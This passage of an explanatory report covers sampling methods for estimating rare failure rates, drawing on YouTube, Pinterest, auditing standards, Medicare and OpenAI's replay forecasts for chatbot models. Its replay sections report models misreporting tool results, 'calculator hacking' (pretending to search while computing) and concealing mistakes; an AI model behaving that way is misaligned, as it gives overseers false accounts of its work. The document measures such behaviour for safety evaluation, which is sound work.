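Barnett tested YouTube's design on a hypothetical population similar to the real one, using YouTube's method, Neyman allocation, to divide 4,000 sampled views among strata. The last column below is derived from the other figures.

| Stratum | Share of all views | Violating share | Views sampled | Violations expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
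| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| All | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

The stratified estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. An estimate from a uniform sample of 4,000 views would have a standard deviation of √(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 4,000), or 0.071 percentage points. Stratification therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 1.7, and a uniform sample would need about 6,900 views to match it.

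The gain is only 1.7, even though the sample contains three times as many violations, because most of the extra violations come from the risky strata, where each one has little effect on the estimate. A violation found in the high-risk stratum adds 1% ÷ 256, or 0.004 percentage points, while one found in the lowest-risk stratum adds 80% ÷ 2,098, or 0.038 points, which is nearly a fifth of the true rate. The sample should contain about one violation from the lowest-risk stratum but could easily contain none or three, so that stratum accounts for about 52% of the remaining variance.

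In the chatbot example, Neyman allocation has the same benefit as using 3.3 times as many prompts, because risk differs much more between strata than in Barnett's example. High-risk conversations are 2,000 times as likely to fail as ordinary ones, while Barnett's high-risk views are only 100 times as likely to violate the rules as his lowest-risk ones.

Barnett also tried splitting each of the four scored strata in two, for a total of nine, but the standard deviation fell only to 0.052 points. He concluded that five strata were enough and found that moving the boundaries between them did not help.

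A better classifier would lower the standard deviation more than extra strata would. With the original five strata, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.046 points if the classifier moved half of the violations in the lowest-risk stratum into the high-risk one.

Even so, YouTube gets most of its precision from the number of reviews. One day's estimate in Barnett's example has a margin of error of about 0.11 percentage points, more than half the rate. Averaging 91 days, or 364,000 views, reduces it to about 0.011 points, close to the 0.01 that YouTube published for early 2021. An AI developer who runs a single test of 4,000 prompts gets about the same precision as a one-day estimate.

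### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples by a continuous risk score instead of using strata. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. Each image or video gets a selection weight based on its impressions, which are the number of times it was shown that day:

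Selection weight = impressions^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly impressions and risk affect the chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item shown twice as often, or with twice the risk score, is about twice as likely to enter the sample. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. New items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median.

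Pinterest has tens of millions of items a day to sample from, so it wants to draw the sample in one pass. The system gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U) ÷ weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, but any item can be selected.

Prevalence is then the ratio of two weighted sums:

Estimated prevalence = (sum over violating sampled items of impressions ÷ chance of selection) ÷ (sum over all sampled items of impressions ÷ chance of selection)

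With both exponents at 1, the impressions cancel out and each item's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (risk score + ε). Suppose a sample has four items with risk scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the first two violate the policy. Ignoring ε, their weights are 1.25, 2, 10 and 20. The estimated prevalence is 3.25 ÷ 33.25, or about 10%, although half of the sampled items are violations.

Pinterest records how each sampled item's impressions divide among countries, parts of the app and other categories, so it can estimate prevalence in different categories without new sampling or labeling. To estimate prevalence in search results, for example, it replaces each item's total impressions in the formula with its impressions in search. A chatbot developer could break down one sample by language or app in the same way, although a small category may contain too few failures for a useful estimate.

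A language model labels the sampled items, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. The risk score affects which items Pinterest selects but not how the model labels them. Labeling with the model is about 15 times as fast as human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Before using the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority verdict of three human reviewers, and people continue to check a random part of each day's sample. Labeling errors can still badly distort measured rates when the content is rare, as a later section explains.

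Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for three policy areas. It calculates that this is enough to detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. Dobi and colleagues treat such figures as a best case because the calculations assume that each day's error is independent. In many policy areas, day-to-day variation comes more from ambiguous cases and shifts in topic than from sampling, so a larger sample alone would not help much.

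### How much Pinterest's risk score helps

Over a year of daily runs, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by impressions alone. But finding more violations doesn't always make an estimate more precise. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential, so the evidence on precision comes from a simulation of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which violate the policy. Each row below shows a sample of 10,000.

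| Exponent on the risk score (γ) | Violating share of the sample | Width of the 95% interval, compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (impressions only) | 0.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 54% |
| 2 | not given | about 46% |
| 4 | 20% | about 157% |

At γ = 1, sampling without a risk score would need about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an equally narrow interval. At γ = 4, violations make up a fifth of the sample, but the estimate is less precise than it would be without a risk score, because the few low-scoring items in the sample have weights large enough to dominate the result.

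The constant ε should protect against this. Adding it to the formula is equivalent to drawing part of the sample by impressions alone, a form of the defensive mixture described earlier. But the simulation sets ε to one millionth, which even at γ = 4 would contribute only about one of the 10,000 draws. A larger ε would limit the weights.

Pinterest's choice of γ = 1 is consistent with the earlier finding that sampling in direct proportion to risk gains nothing, because γ = 1 samples in proportion to the scores, which are not probabilities. In the simulation, an item with a score of 0.8 has about a 72% chance of being a violation, while an item with a score of 0.2 has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Pinterest's method samples the first item four times as heavily as the second, far less than sampling in proportion to risk would.

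Dobi and colleagues also tested what happens when the risk score becomes less accurate. With a badly degraded score, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average. The interval became 63% wider but was still about 12% narrower than with impressions alone. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it checks that samples drawn with the old and new scores give the same prevalence within the margin of error.

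### Estimating what moderation misses

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. The usual definition, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless when violations are rare.

Wei and colleagues show this with a filter that removes comments containing any of ten words. They applied it to about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate.

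They argue that platforms should instead report precision, which is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. A platform with low precision is suppressing legitimate speech, and one with low recall is leaving up content that may be discriminatory. The word filter had a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%.

Precision is easy to estimate from a random sample of removed posts. Recall is harder because it depends on how many violations the platform missed:

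Recall = violations removed ÷ (violations removed + violations missed)

The filter removed about 33,000 toxic comments and missed about 67,000, which made up 4.1% of the comments that remained. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value would take 2,247 labels with uniform sampling. If only 1 in 1,000 remaining comments were toxic, the same relative precision would take about 96,000 labels.

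Wei and colleagues used stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels. They trained a language model to score the remaining comments, divided them into eight equal strata by score, and labeled a pilot of 50 comments from each. They then used the pilot results to decide how many more comments to label in each stratum. This took about 940 labels in total, 58% fewer than uniform sampling. Using a much simpler classifier based on individual words took about 1,240.

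With the best possible strata and allocation, 353 labels would have been enough, but choosing that design would require knowing in advance which comments were toxic. Adding more strata did not help when violations were rarer, because the pilot then had fewer comments per stratum.

The savings were smaller on real data. Wei and colleagues sampled comments from six Reddit forums to estimate how many personal attacks moderators had missed. They calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than uniform sampling. Their classifier was trained on a seventh forum, which may partly explain the smaller savings. Moderators' estimated recall ranged from 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal advice forum. These figures are upper limits because Wei and colleagues had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack.

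The law also does not specify which posts a platform should test. A platform could report recall for everything visible on its site or only for posts users had flagged, and the two results might differ greatly.

An AI developer could estimate the recall of a safety filter in the same way. Blocked requests are easy to find and check, but the harmful requests the filter missed are scattered through all the traffic it allowed. Sampling that traffic by risk score would reduce the number of conversations graders need to read.

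### Posts exist before sampling, but a new model's answers do not

A developer measuring last month's prevalence of harmful content can copy YouTube's design almost unchanged, because the conversations already exist and a classifier can score both the prompts and the answers. Grouping conversations by how harmful the answers look is valid for measuring prevalence but, as explained earlier, not for comparing two models.

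When a platform reviews a video, the label applies to every view of it, and some videos have millions. But most chatbot conversations are unique and have only one reader, so each label covers one conversation.

Testing a model before release is harder because the developer must generate every answer before grading it, and can base risk scores only on the prompts. This limits how much even a perfect classifier can help. A perfect classifier of videos would put all the violations in one stratum, leaving no uncertainty. But if a model fails on a certain prompt 20% of the time, a perfect classifier of prompts can only assign that prompt a risk of 20%. In the chatbot example, if every conversation in a stratum carries the same risk, sorting the prompts more finely cannot reduce the standard error below the 0.012 percentage points achieved with Neyman allocation.

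Test results for a model also stay valid for less time than a reviewer's verdict on a video, which holds until the rules change because the video doesn't change. A model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, and a new version may fail on different kinds of prompts. A developer who allocates samples using failure rates from the previous 90 days could therefore sample too little from a stratum where the new model has become worse. The estimate would then be less precise until the developer had enough results from the new model to correct the allocation.

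## How financial and government auditors sample for rare errors

Financial auditors measure errors in dollars, so one $1 million error counts as much as 100,000 errors of $10. Most safety tests instead count every failure equally, as YouTube does with views of violating videos. Auditors also have a method for drawing conclusions from a sample that contains no errors, which is a common result. An AI evaluator can use both methods, but needs a measure of severity in place of dollars.

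### Checking every large item

Auditors test a company's records, such as its unpaid invoices, by comparing some of them with other evidence. Before they start, they set a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error they could accept. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US public companies, they then check every item that is too important to risk leaving out of a sample, such as one so large that an error in it could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself. Statisticians call these items a certainty stratum because each is certain to be selected, which gives it a sampling weight of one.

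Auditors sample the remaining items and project the errors they find onto all of those items. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatements and projects a total of $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from the certainty stratum and compares the sum with the tolerable misstatement. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, a total of $10,000 is reassuring, but a total close to $50,000 is not, because the true error could easily exceed that limit.

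The compromise design for the chatbot tests all 1,000 high-risk conversations from the month, so it already has a certainty stratum, but the model's answers still vary from run to run.

If the documents for a sampled item are missing, the auditor can leave the item unexamined as long as counting it as wrong would not change the conclusion. An evaluator can apply the same check to ungraded responses. In the chatbot's stratified sample of 10,000, even five ungraded ordinary conversations would matter, because counting them as failures would raise the estimate from 515 per million to about 1,100.

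ISA 530, the international sampling standard, which the UK regulator FRC publishes for British auditors, reserves the term "anomaly" for an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population. If the chatbot's developer discarded the single failure found among 8,105 ordinary conversations as a fluke, the estimate would fall from 515 to 394 per million.

### Giving every dollar an equal chance

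In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor samples dollars instead of items. The auditor treats all the recorded dollars as one long sequence, picks dollars at equal intervals, and checks the items they belong to. With $10 million of records and 300 sampled dollars, the interval is $33,333. A $20,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one, and any invoice of $33,333 or more is certain to be selected. Auditors examine items above the interval separately.

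For each sampled dollar, the auditor records the item's taint, which is its error divided by its recorded amount. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey from the late 1980s, illustrates this with five items:

| Item | Recorded amount | Overstatement | Taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $30 | 10% |
| 2 | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| 3 | $600 | $60 | 10% |
| 4 | $200 | $50 | 25% |
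| 5 | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| All | $2,000 | $280 | |

The plain average of the five taints is 30%, which would imply a total error of $600. But item 2 holds 40% of the dollars and item 5 only 5%. The average taint of a randomly chosen dollar is

(0.15 × 10%) + (0.40 × 5%) + (0.30 × 10%) + (0.10 × 25%) + (0.05 × 100%) = 14%

and 14% of $2,000 is $280, the true total.

Horgan cites a 1988 survey in which all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used monetary-unit sampling to some degree. It directs effort to the items with the greatest potential for large overstatements, and these are also more likely to be wrong. In 55 sets of customer accounts, the median error rate was 2.4% of items, but 4.0% when researchers counted dollars. (They had chosen sets with many errors, so typical rates are probably lower.)

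The method is poor at finding amounts recorded too low. An invoice recorded at $10 instead of $10,000 has almost no chance of being selected, and a sale missing from the records has none. An auditor can look for missing sales by sampling shipping documents instead.

### What a sample with no errors shows

If a share p of the dollars is wrong, the chance that n randomly sampled dollars include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, it is approximately

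Upper bound = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An auditor who samples 300 dollars and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the dollars are wrong. For $10 million of records, that is a total overstatement of at most $100,000, provided that no item is overstated by more than its recorded amount. The PCAOB gives an example with company procedures, such as requiring a manager's approval for payments. If 60 sampled transactions all followed the procedure, an auditor may accept that the true rate of violations is below 5%, which is 3 ÷ 60.

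If a random sample of 2,000 ordinary chatbot conversations contains no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.15%, which is 15 times the true rate. At that bound, ordinary conversations would account for about 1,470 failures per million conversations of all types, three times the chatbot's actual total. Like sampling weights, the bound doesn't work for handpicked prompts.

A test that allows no failures is hard to pass. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit in the 300-item example, the sample will contain no failures only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate must be about 0.035% or lower.

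Auditors sometimes accept less certainty from a sample because they have other evidence. Suppose an auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of overlooking a serious misstatement. Suppose also that the company's controls would miss it half the time, and the auditor's other checks would miss 30% of what remained. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing it, since 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. The auditor would need 110 error-free dollars in the sample, instead of 300, to support the 1% limit.

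An AI developer could make the same argument about filters and monitoring, but its percentages would be judgments, as the auditor's are. Each percentage must also apply to the failures that earlier safeguards missed, because a prompt that makes the model fail may be especially likely to get past the filter.

### When the sample contains an error

Standard margins of error work badly when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, which would imply perfect certainty. The problem remains when the sample contains only a few errors. In a simulation with errors in 1% of items and samples of 100, the true total exceeded the upper limit of a standard 95% interval 48.5% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

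Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented a solution in 1963, developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University. The Stringer bound starts from the bound for a sample with no errors and adds an amount for each error found:

Upper bound = total value × [P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) × t₁ + (P₂ − P₁) × t₂ + …]

Here P₀, P₁ and P₂ are the 95% upper bounds on the error rate when a sample contains zero, one or two errors, and t₁ is the largest taint found, t₂ the next largest, and so on. With 300 sampled dollars, P₀ is 1.00%, P₁ is 1.58% and P₂ is 2.10%. If the only error is an item overstated by half, the bound is

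1.00% + (0.58% × 0.5) = 1.29%

or $129,000 of the $10 million. If the whole recorded amount were false, the bound would be 1.58%.

The best single estimate is much lower: 0.5 ÷ 300 × $10 million, or about $16,700. Most of the bound comes from the initial $100,000, which allows for errors the sample missed and assumes each is a complete overstatement. The errors auditors find are usually smaller than that, so critics consider the bound too cautious.

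In the simulation studies covered by the National Academies Press survey, the bound was at least as reliable as its stated confidence level and often more so, although nobody had yet proved that this always holds. When the bound is too cautious, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the accounts contain a serious error and spend money on more testing.

The multinomial bound, an alternative to Stringer's, is calculated from the number of taints in each of several categories. It was tighter than Stringer's in a comparison of three methods, and its actual confidence level was close to the intended 95%, but it becomes hard to compute as the number of errors grows. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* proposes another replacement, designed for the very uneven distribution of errors in accounts.

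An auditor needs a reliable upper bound on the amount of error to avoid overlooking errors. A tax agency that uses a sample to demand more tax needs a reliable lower bound on the amount owed to avoid charging too much. Similarly, a developer who says a model rarely causes harm should report the upper bound on the rate of harm, and a critic who says it often does should report the lower bound.

### Medicare's improper payment rate

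The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, and publishes a yearly estimate of payments that broke the program's rules. According to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, CMS reviews a stratified random sample of claims from traditional Medicare, which pays for each service separately. It asks doctors, hospitals and suppliers for supporting documents, normally within 45 days, and checks whether Medicare should have paid each claim.

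For fiscal year 2025, CMS estimated that 6.55% of payments were improper, or $28.83 billion of $439.88 billion. The estimate used claims from July 2023 through June 2024.

| Claim type | Payments (billions) | Improper payment rate | Improper payments (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A providers, excluding most hospital inpatient care | $197.9 | 6.67% | $13.20 |
| Part B providers, such as doctors | $114.0 | 8.44% | $9.62 |
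| Most hospital inpatient care | $118.6 | 3.15% | $3.74 |
| Medical equipment and supplies | $9.4 | 24.12% | $2.27 |
| All | $439.9 | 6.55% | $28.83 |

Dividing each type's improper payments by its improper payment rate gives its total payments, except for hospital inpatient care, which accounts for the remainder. CMS lists $4.61 billion in improper hospital payments, but only $3.74 billion is consistent with both its hospital rate and its overall total. The larger amount may not include the adjustment CMS makes to the hospital rate for denied claims that hospitals bill again under another part of Medicare.

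Nearly a quarter of Medicare's spending on medical equipment was improper, but equipment is such a small part of Medicare's total spending that it accounted for only 8% of all improper payments.

CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2% for the 2025 improper payment rate. The rate was 12.09% in 2015 and 7.66% in 2024, when the interval was 7.2% to 8.1%. Although the two intervals meet at 7.2%, the fall of 1.1 points from 2024 to 2025 is unlikely to be due to chance, because its margin of error is only about 0.8 points if the two samples are independent.

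The improper payment rate includes underpayments and payments that CMS had too little information to judge, so a doctor who provided the right treatment but didn't send the records can add to it. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) and MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, both warn against the common mistake of reading the rate as a measure of fraud. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, uses the term "unknown payment" for a payment that might have been proper but lacks the documents to show it.

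Reasonable people could leave such payments out, count them all as errors or report them separately, and that choice alone would change the estimated rate. An AI evaluator faces the same choice when a transcript is incomplete or a grader can't tell whether a response caused harm.

The rate also can't replace an assessment of particular risks. *Medicare*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, criticizes CMS's process for managing fraud risks because it does not assess their likelihood or impact. GAO found that medical equipment suppliers might be able to get around the screening meant to keep out fraudulent companies.

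### Weighting failures by severity

For AI harm, severity takes the place of money, and the quantity to estimate is frequency multiplied by severity:

Total harm = sum over strata of (number of failures × average severity)

The table applies this to the chatbot before and after its mitigation, using three invented severity scales. Each scale lists the scores for a single failure in an ordinary, a borderline and a high-risk conversation, in that order.

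| Severity scores | Harm per million conversations, before | Harm per million conversations, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 488 | 338 | 31% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1,278 | 678 | 47% |
| 1, 5, 50 | 11,048 | 3,548 | 68% |

The choice of scale more than doubles the apparent benefit of the mitigation and changes the best way to divide the sample. When each failure counted equally, Neyman allocation assigned 8,105 of 10,000 prompts to ordinary conversations. With scores of 1, 5 and 50, it assigns about 2,500 prompts to ordinary conversations, 2,400 to borderline ones and 5,100 to high-risk ones. The developer would need more than five months of logs to find that many high-risk conversations.

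Monetary-unit sampling is harder to copy because it relies on invoice amounts recorded before the audit, and a response has no severity until the model has written it. An evaluator could assign each conversation the severity of its worst plausible failure and sample in proportion to that. The taint would be the actual severity divided by the worst plausible severity. On the third scale, the million conversations have a combined worst-case severity of 1,125,000 points. If 300 conversations sampled this way contained no failures, the upper bound on harm would be 1% of that total, or 11,250 points.

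This bound holds only if the worst-case scores are right. An asset can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, but the worst outcome of a chatbot conversation is harder to determine. A chatbot could respond to a recipe request by encouraging self-harm. An evaluator who had scored that conversation as nearly harmless would be unlikely to sample it and would underestimate the damage it could do.

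Severity scores are easier to dispute than dollar amounts. Two $50 errors cost as much as one $100 error, but nobody can show that 50 careless replies to mildly distressed users do as much harm as one reply that helps someone attempt suicide. The harm also depends on what the user does next, which the evaluator usually can't see. Clinicians reviewing ChatGPT's responses often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, and they would probably disagree more about how much worse one bad reply is than another.

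Some evaluators avoid a numerical scale by counting only failures above a threshold. Zhang's rates of serious misbehavior by coding agents use this method, which in effect scores each serious failure as one and each milder failure as zero. OpenAI assigned severity levels when it replayed coding sessions, as the next section describes. Publishing the number of failures at each level lets readers apply their own weights.

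Auditors who discover fraud ordinarily have to consider its wider implications, even if the amount is small, because it raises doubts about other records and the people who prepared them. Likewise, an evaluator who finds one transcript in which a model deliberately concealed a mistake should investigate it, even if it barely changes the average score.

When a decision depends on severity, the evaluator can calculate how severe one kind of failure would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example, a mitigation prevented 150 self-harm failures per million conversations but caused 980 needless refusals. The mitigation reduces total harm if a self-harm failure is, on average, more than about 6.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Most people could agree that it is, even if they could never agree on an exact severity score.

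## Replaying real conversations with a new model

An unreleased model has no conversations with users to sample, so OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes a reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that fail is a forecast of how often the new model will fail after release, which OpenAI can check once people are using it.

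### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. OpenAI uses an automated audit for this.
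4. Fix the list of categories and the grader's instructions. The failure rate in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 20 categories for GPT-5.4 were 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results.

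A replay samples conversations uniformly, so harmless ones dilute it as much as they would any other uniform sample. OpenAI gets around this by using very large samples. For the invented chatbot, detecting the effect of the self-harm mitigation takes between 52,000 and 253,000 random conversations when both versions answer the same ones, and OpenAI's samples are in or above that range. A small developer can rarely replay that many.

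Each replay tests only one reply from the new model, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. If the new model would have steered a conversation in a safer direction ten messages earlier, the replay can't show it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That result may not hold for a mitigation designed to act early in long conversations, so a developer testing such a mitigation should also use simulated users.

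The audit in step 3 has one known success, which was retrospective. GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on replayed conversations and concluded that it would have exposed this behavior before release.

An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The auditors calculated that it should have caught anything that occurred in at least 0.003% of turns. A behavior that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit always catches a behavior that appears at least ten times, and one success is weak evidence for that.

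### Predicting whether a problem will grow

Williams and colleagues compared the replay's forecasts with those from OpenAI's hard-case sets, which cover nine of the categories. OpenAI replaced its model three times in the period, so there were 27 cases in which a failure rate could rise or fall.

In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard-case sets did so in seven (54%). The two methods gave different predictions in five cases, and the replay was correct in all five.

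Three of those five cases concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the hard cases, so the comparison is partly with a saturated test set. Extremism was also rare in real traffic, at no more than 4.6 violations per 100,000 turns, so the changes are based on few examples. Without the extremism cases, the replay was right in nine of ten and the hard-case sets in seven of ten.

For the 14 smaller changes, the replay predicted eight correctly and the hard-case sets nine, so neither did much better than chance. Across all tracked categories, including those with no hard-case set, the replay correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes.

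### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI also forecasts how common each problem will be. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, such as forecasting a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as 15 or 6.7.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because Williams and colleagues finalized them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows failures per 100,000 turns for nine of the 20 categories.

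| Category | Actual rate | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate | Estimate from hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | None |
| Misreported tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | None |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | None |
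| Violent illegal behavior | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Nonviolent illegal behavior | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

The replay was most accurate for misreported tool results, where it predicted a threefold increase almost exactly. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

To compare forecasting methods formally, Williams and colleagues used a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct:

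Score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here K is the number of failures found in N real replies, and p is the forecast rate. Lower scores are better, and the scores were averaged over categories.

The replay scored better than the hard-case estimates in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 for the average. The paper warns against treating this as confirmation, because an error in the hard-case estimates was corrected after the outcomes had been seen. The p-value was 0.006 before the correction and 0.13 with the original forecasts from March 2026.

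It was harder to beat the assumption that failure rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The replay scored better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score gives common failures the most weight, and the average favors the replay if we leave out one common category, fabricated facts, where OpenAI's grader is known to be less precise.

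The replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. A no-change forecast does well when little changes, but developers can never use it to learn that a new model is worse.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product or because people's conversations change. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's *own* conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then match reality, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the replay environment or from chance. In symbols,

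Forecast ÷ actual rate = (old conversations replayed ÷ new conversations replayed) × (new conversations replayed ÷ actual rate)

The first factor is the effect of the changed mix of conversations, and the second is the effect of the environment. Suppose the invented chatbot's developer forecasts 25 failures per 100,000 from old conversations, later gets 20 by replaying new ones, and observes 40 in real use. The changed mix raised the forecast by a factor of 1.25 and the environment halved it, so the forecast was 0.625 times the observed rate. The two errors partly cancel, which can make a poor replay look more accurate than it is.

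For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to run the model differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. To reduce the other kind of error, they suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, since failure rates often drift while a single model is in use.

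Replays are more reliable for measuring a mitigation's relative effect than for estimating prevalence, provided that errors in the environment change both chatbot versions' failure rates by the same factor. If the environment halves every failure rate, for example, the chatbot's prevalence appears to fall from 24.4 to 16.9 per 100,000 instead of from 48.8 to 33.8, but both are reductions of 31%.

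### Hard-case scores don't convert to real rates

Dividing hard-case scores by about 300 is not a valid way to estimate real rates, although that is the ratio in GPT-5.5's harassment results (17.8% on hard cases and an estimated 0.056% of real turns). The data from earlier models show why. Real rates in the table are per 100,000 turns.

| Model | Harassment, hard cases | Harassment, real rate | Sexual content, hard cases | Sexual content, real rate |
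|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.1% | 32.0 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.4% | 70.4 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.0% | 56.0 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 63.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

For harassment, the hard-case rate was about 750 times the real rate with GPT-5 and about 330 times with GPT-5.4. For sexual content, the ratio ranged from 44 to 125. The two harassment rates rose and fell together, but the two sexual content rates moved in opposite directions at two of the three model changes.

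Williams and colleagues used a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used the line to convert GPT-5.4's hard-case score. Three points are very few for fitting a line. Compared with the replay, the method did worst on sexual content and nonviolent illegal behavior, which together account for about three quarters of the replay's advantage. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard cases for nonviolent illegal behavior, and the line gave a forecast 16 times too low.

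### What this means for oversampling

Williams and colleagues found that a large random sample usually forecasts real rates better than a hand-picked set of difficult cases does. OpenAI's hard-case sets were not probability samples, so they had no sampling weights to apply and had to use the fitted line instead. Because they didn't test stratified sampling with weights, their results don't show that testers should stop oversampling risky conversations.

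A fair test would draw two samples of the same size from one log of conversations, one uniformly and one that oversamples risky conversations. It would then replay both and reweight the second sample's results to match real traffic. Williams and colleagues leave stratified sampling to future work and propose it for very rare failures, such as those that occur once in ten million conversations, which a replay of a million would probably miss.

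The two methods should combine easily, because a developer can sort the logged conversations into strata before replaying them. The strata could even depend on whether the old model's original reply failed. Replaying only past failures biases the comparison in favor of the new model, but the developer can remove this bias by also sampling the other conversations and weighting the results. In the earlier example, the old model failed in 200 of 1,000 high-risk conversations, and an equally unsafe new model failed in 40 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800. Suppose the developer replays all 200 past failures and a random 200 of the other 800 conversations. The new model should fail about 40 times in each group. Each failure in the second group counts four times, because only a quarter of those conversations were replayed, so the estimate is 40 + (4 × 40) = 200 failures per 1,000, which matches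 the new model's actual rate.

### Replay forecasts in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was the first to include forecasts of this kind. It predicted that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 in real traffic. Their revised forecast of 36.5 was further off, although they had changed the replay to make it more realistic.

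The GPT-5.5 forecast of 0.056%, or 56 per 100,000, covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because ChatGPT has other safeguards. Nobody has properly checked the forecast because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company changed its replay system so much after the GPT-5.5 release that it could not fairly compare the old forecasts with real traffic. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

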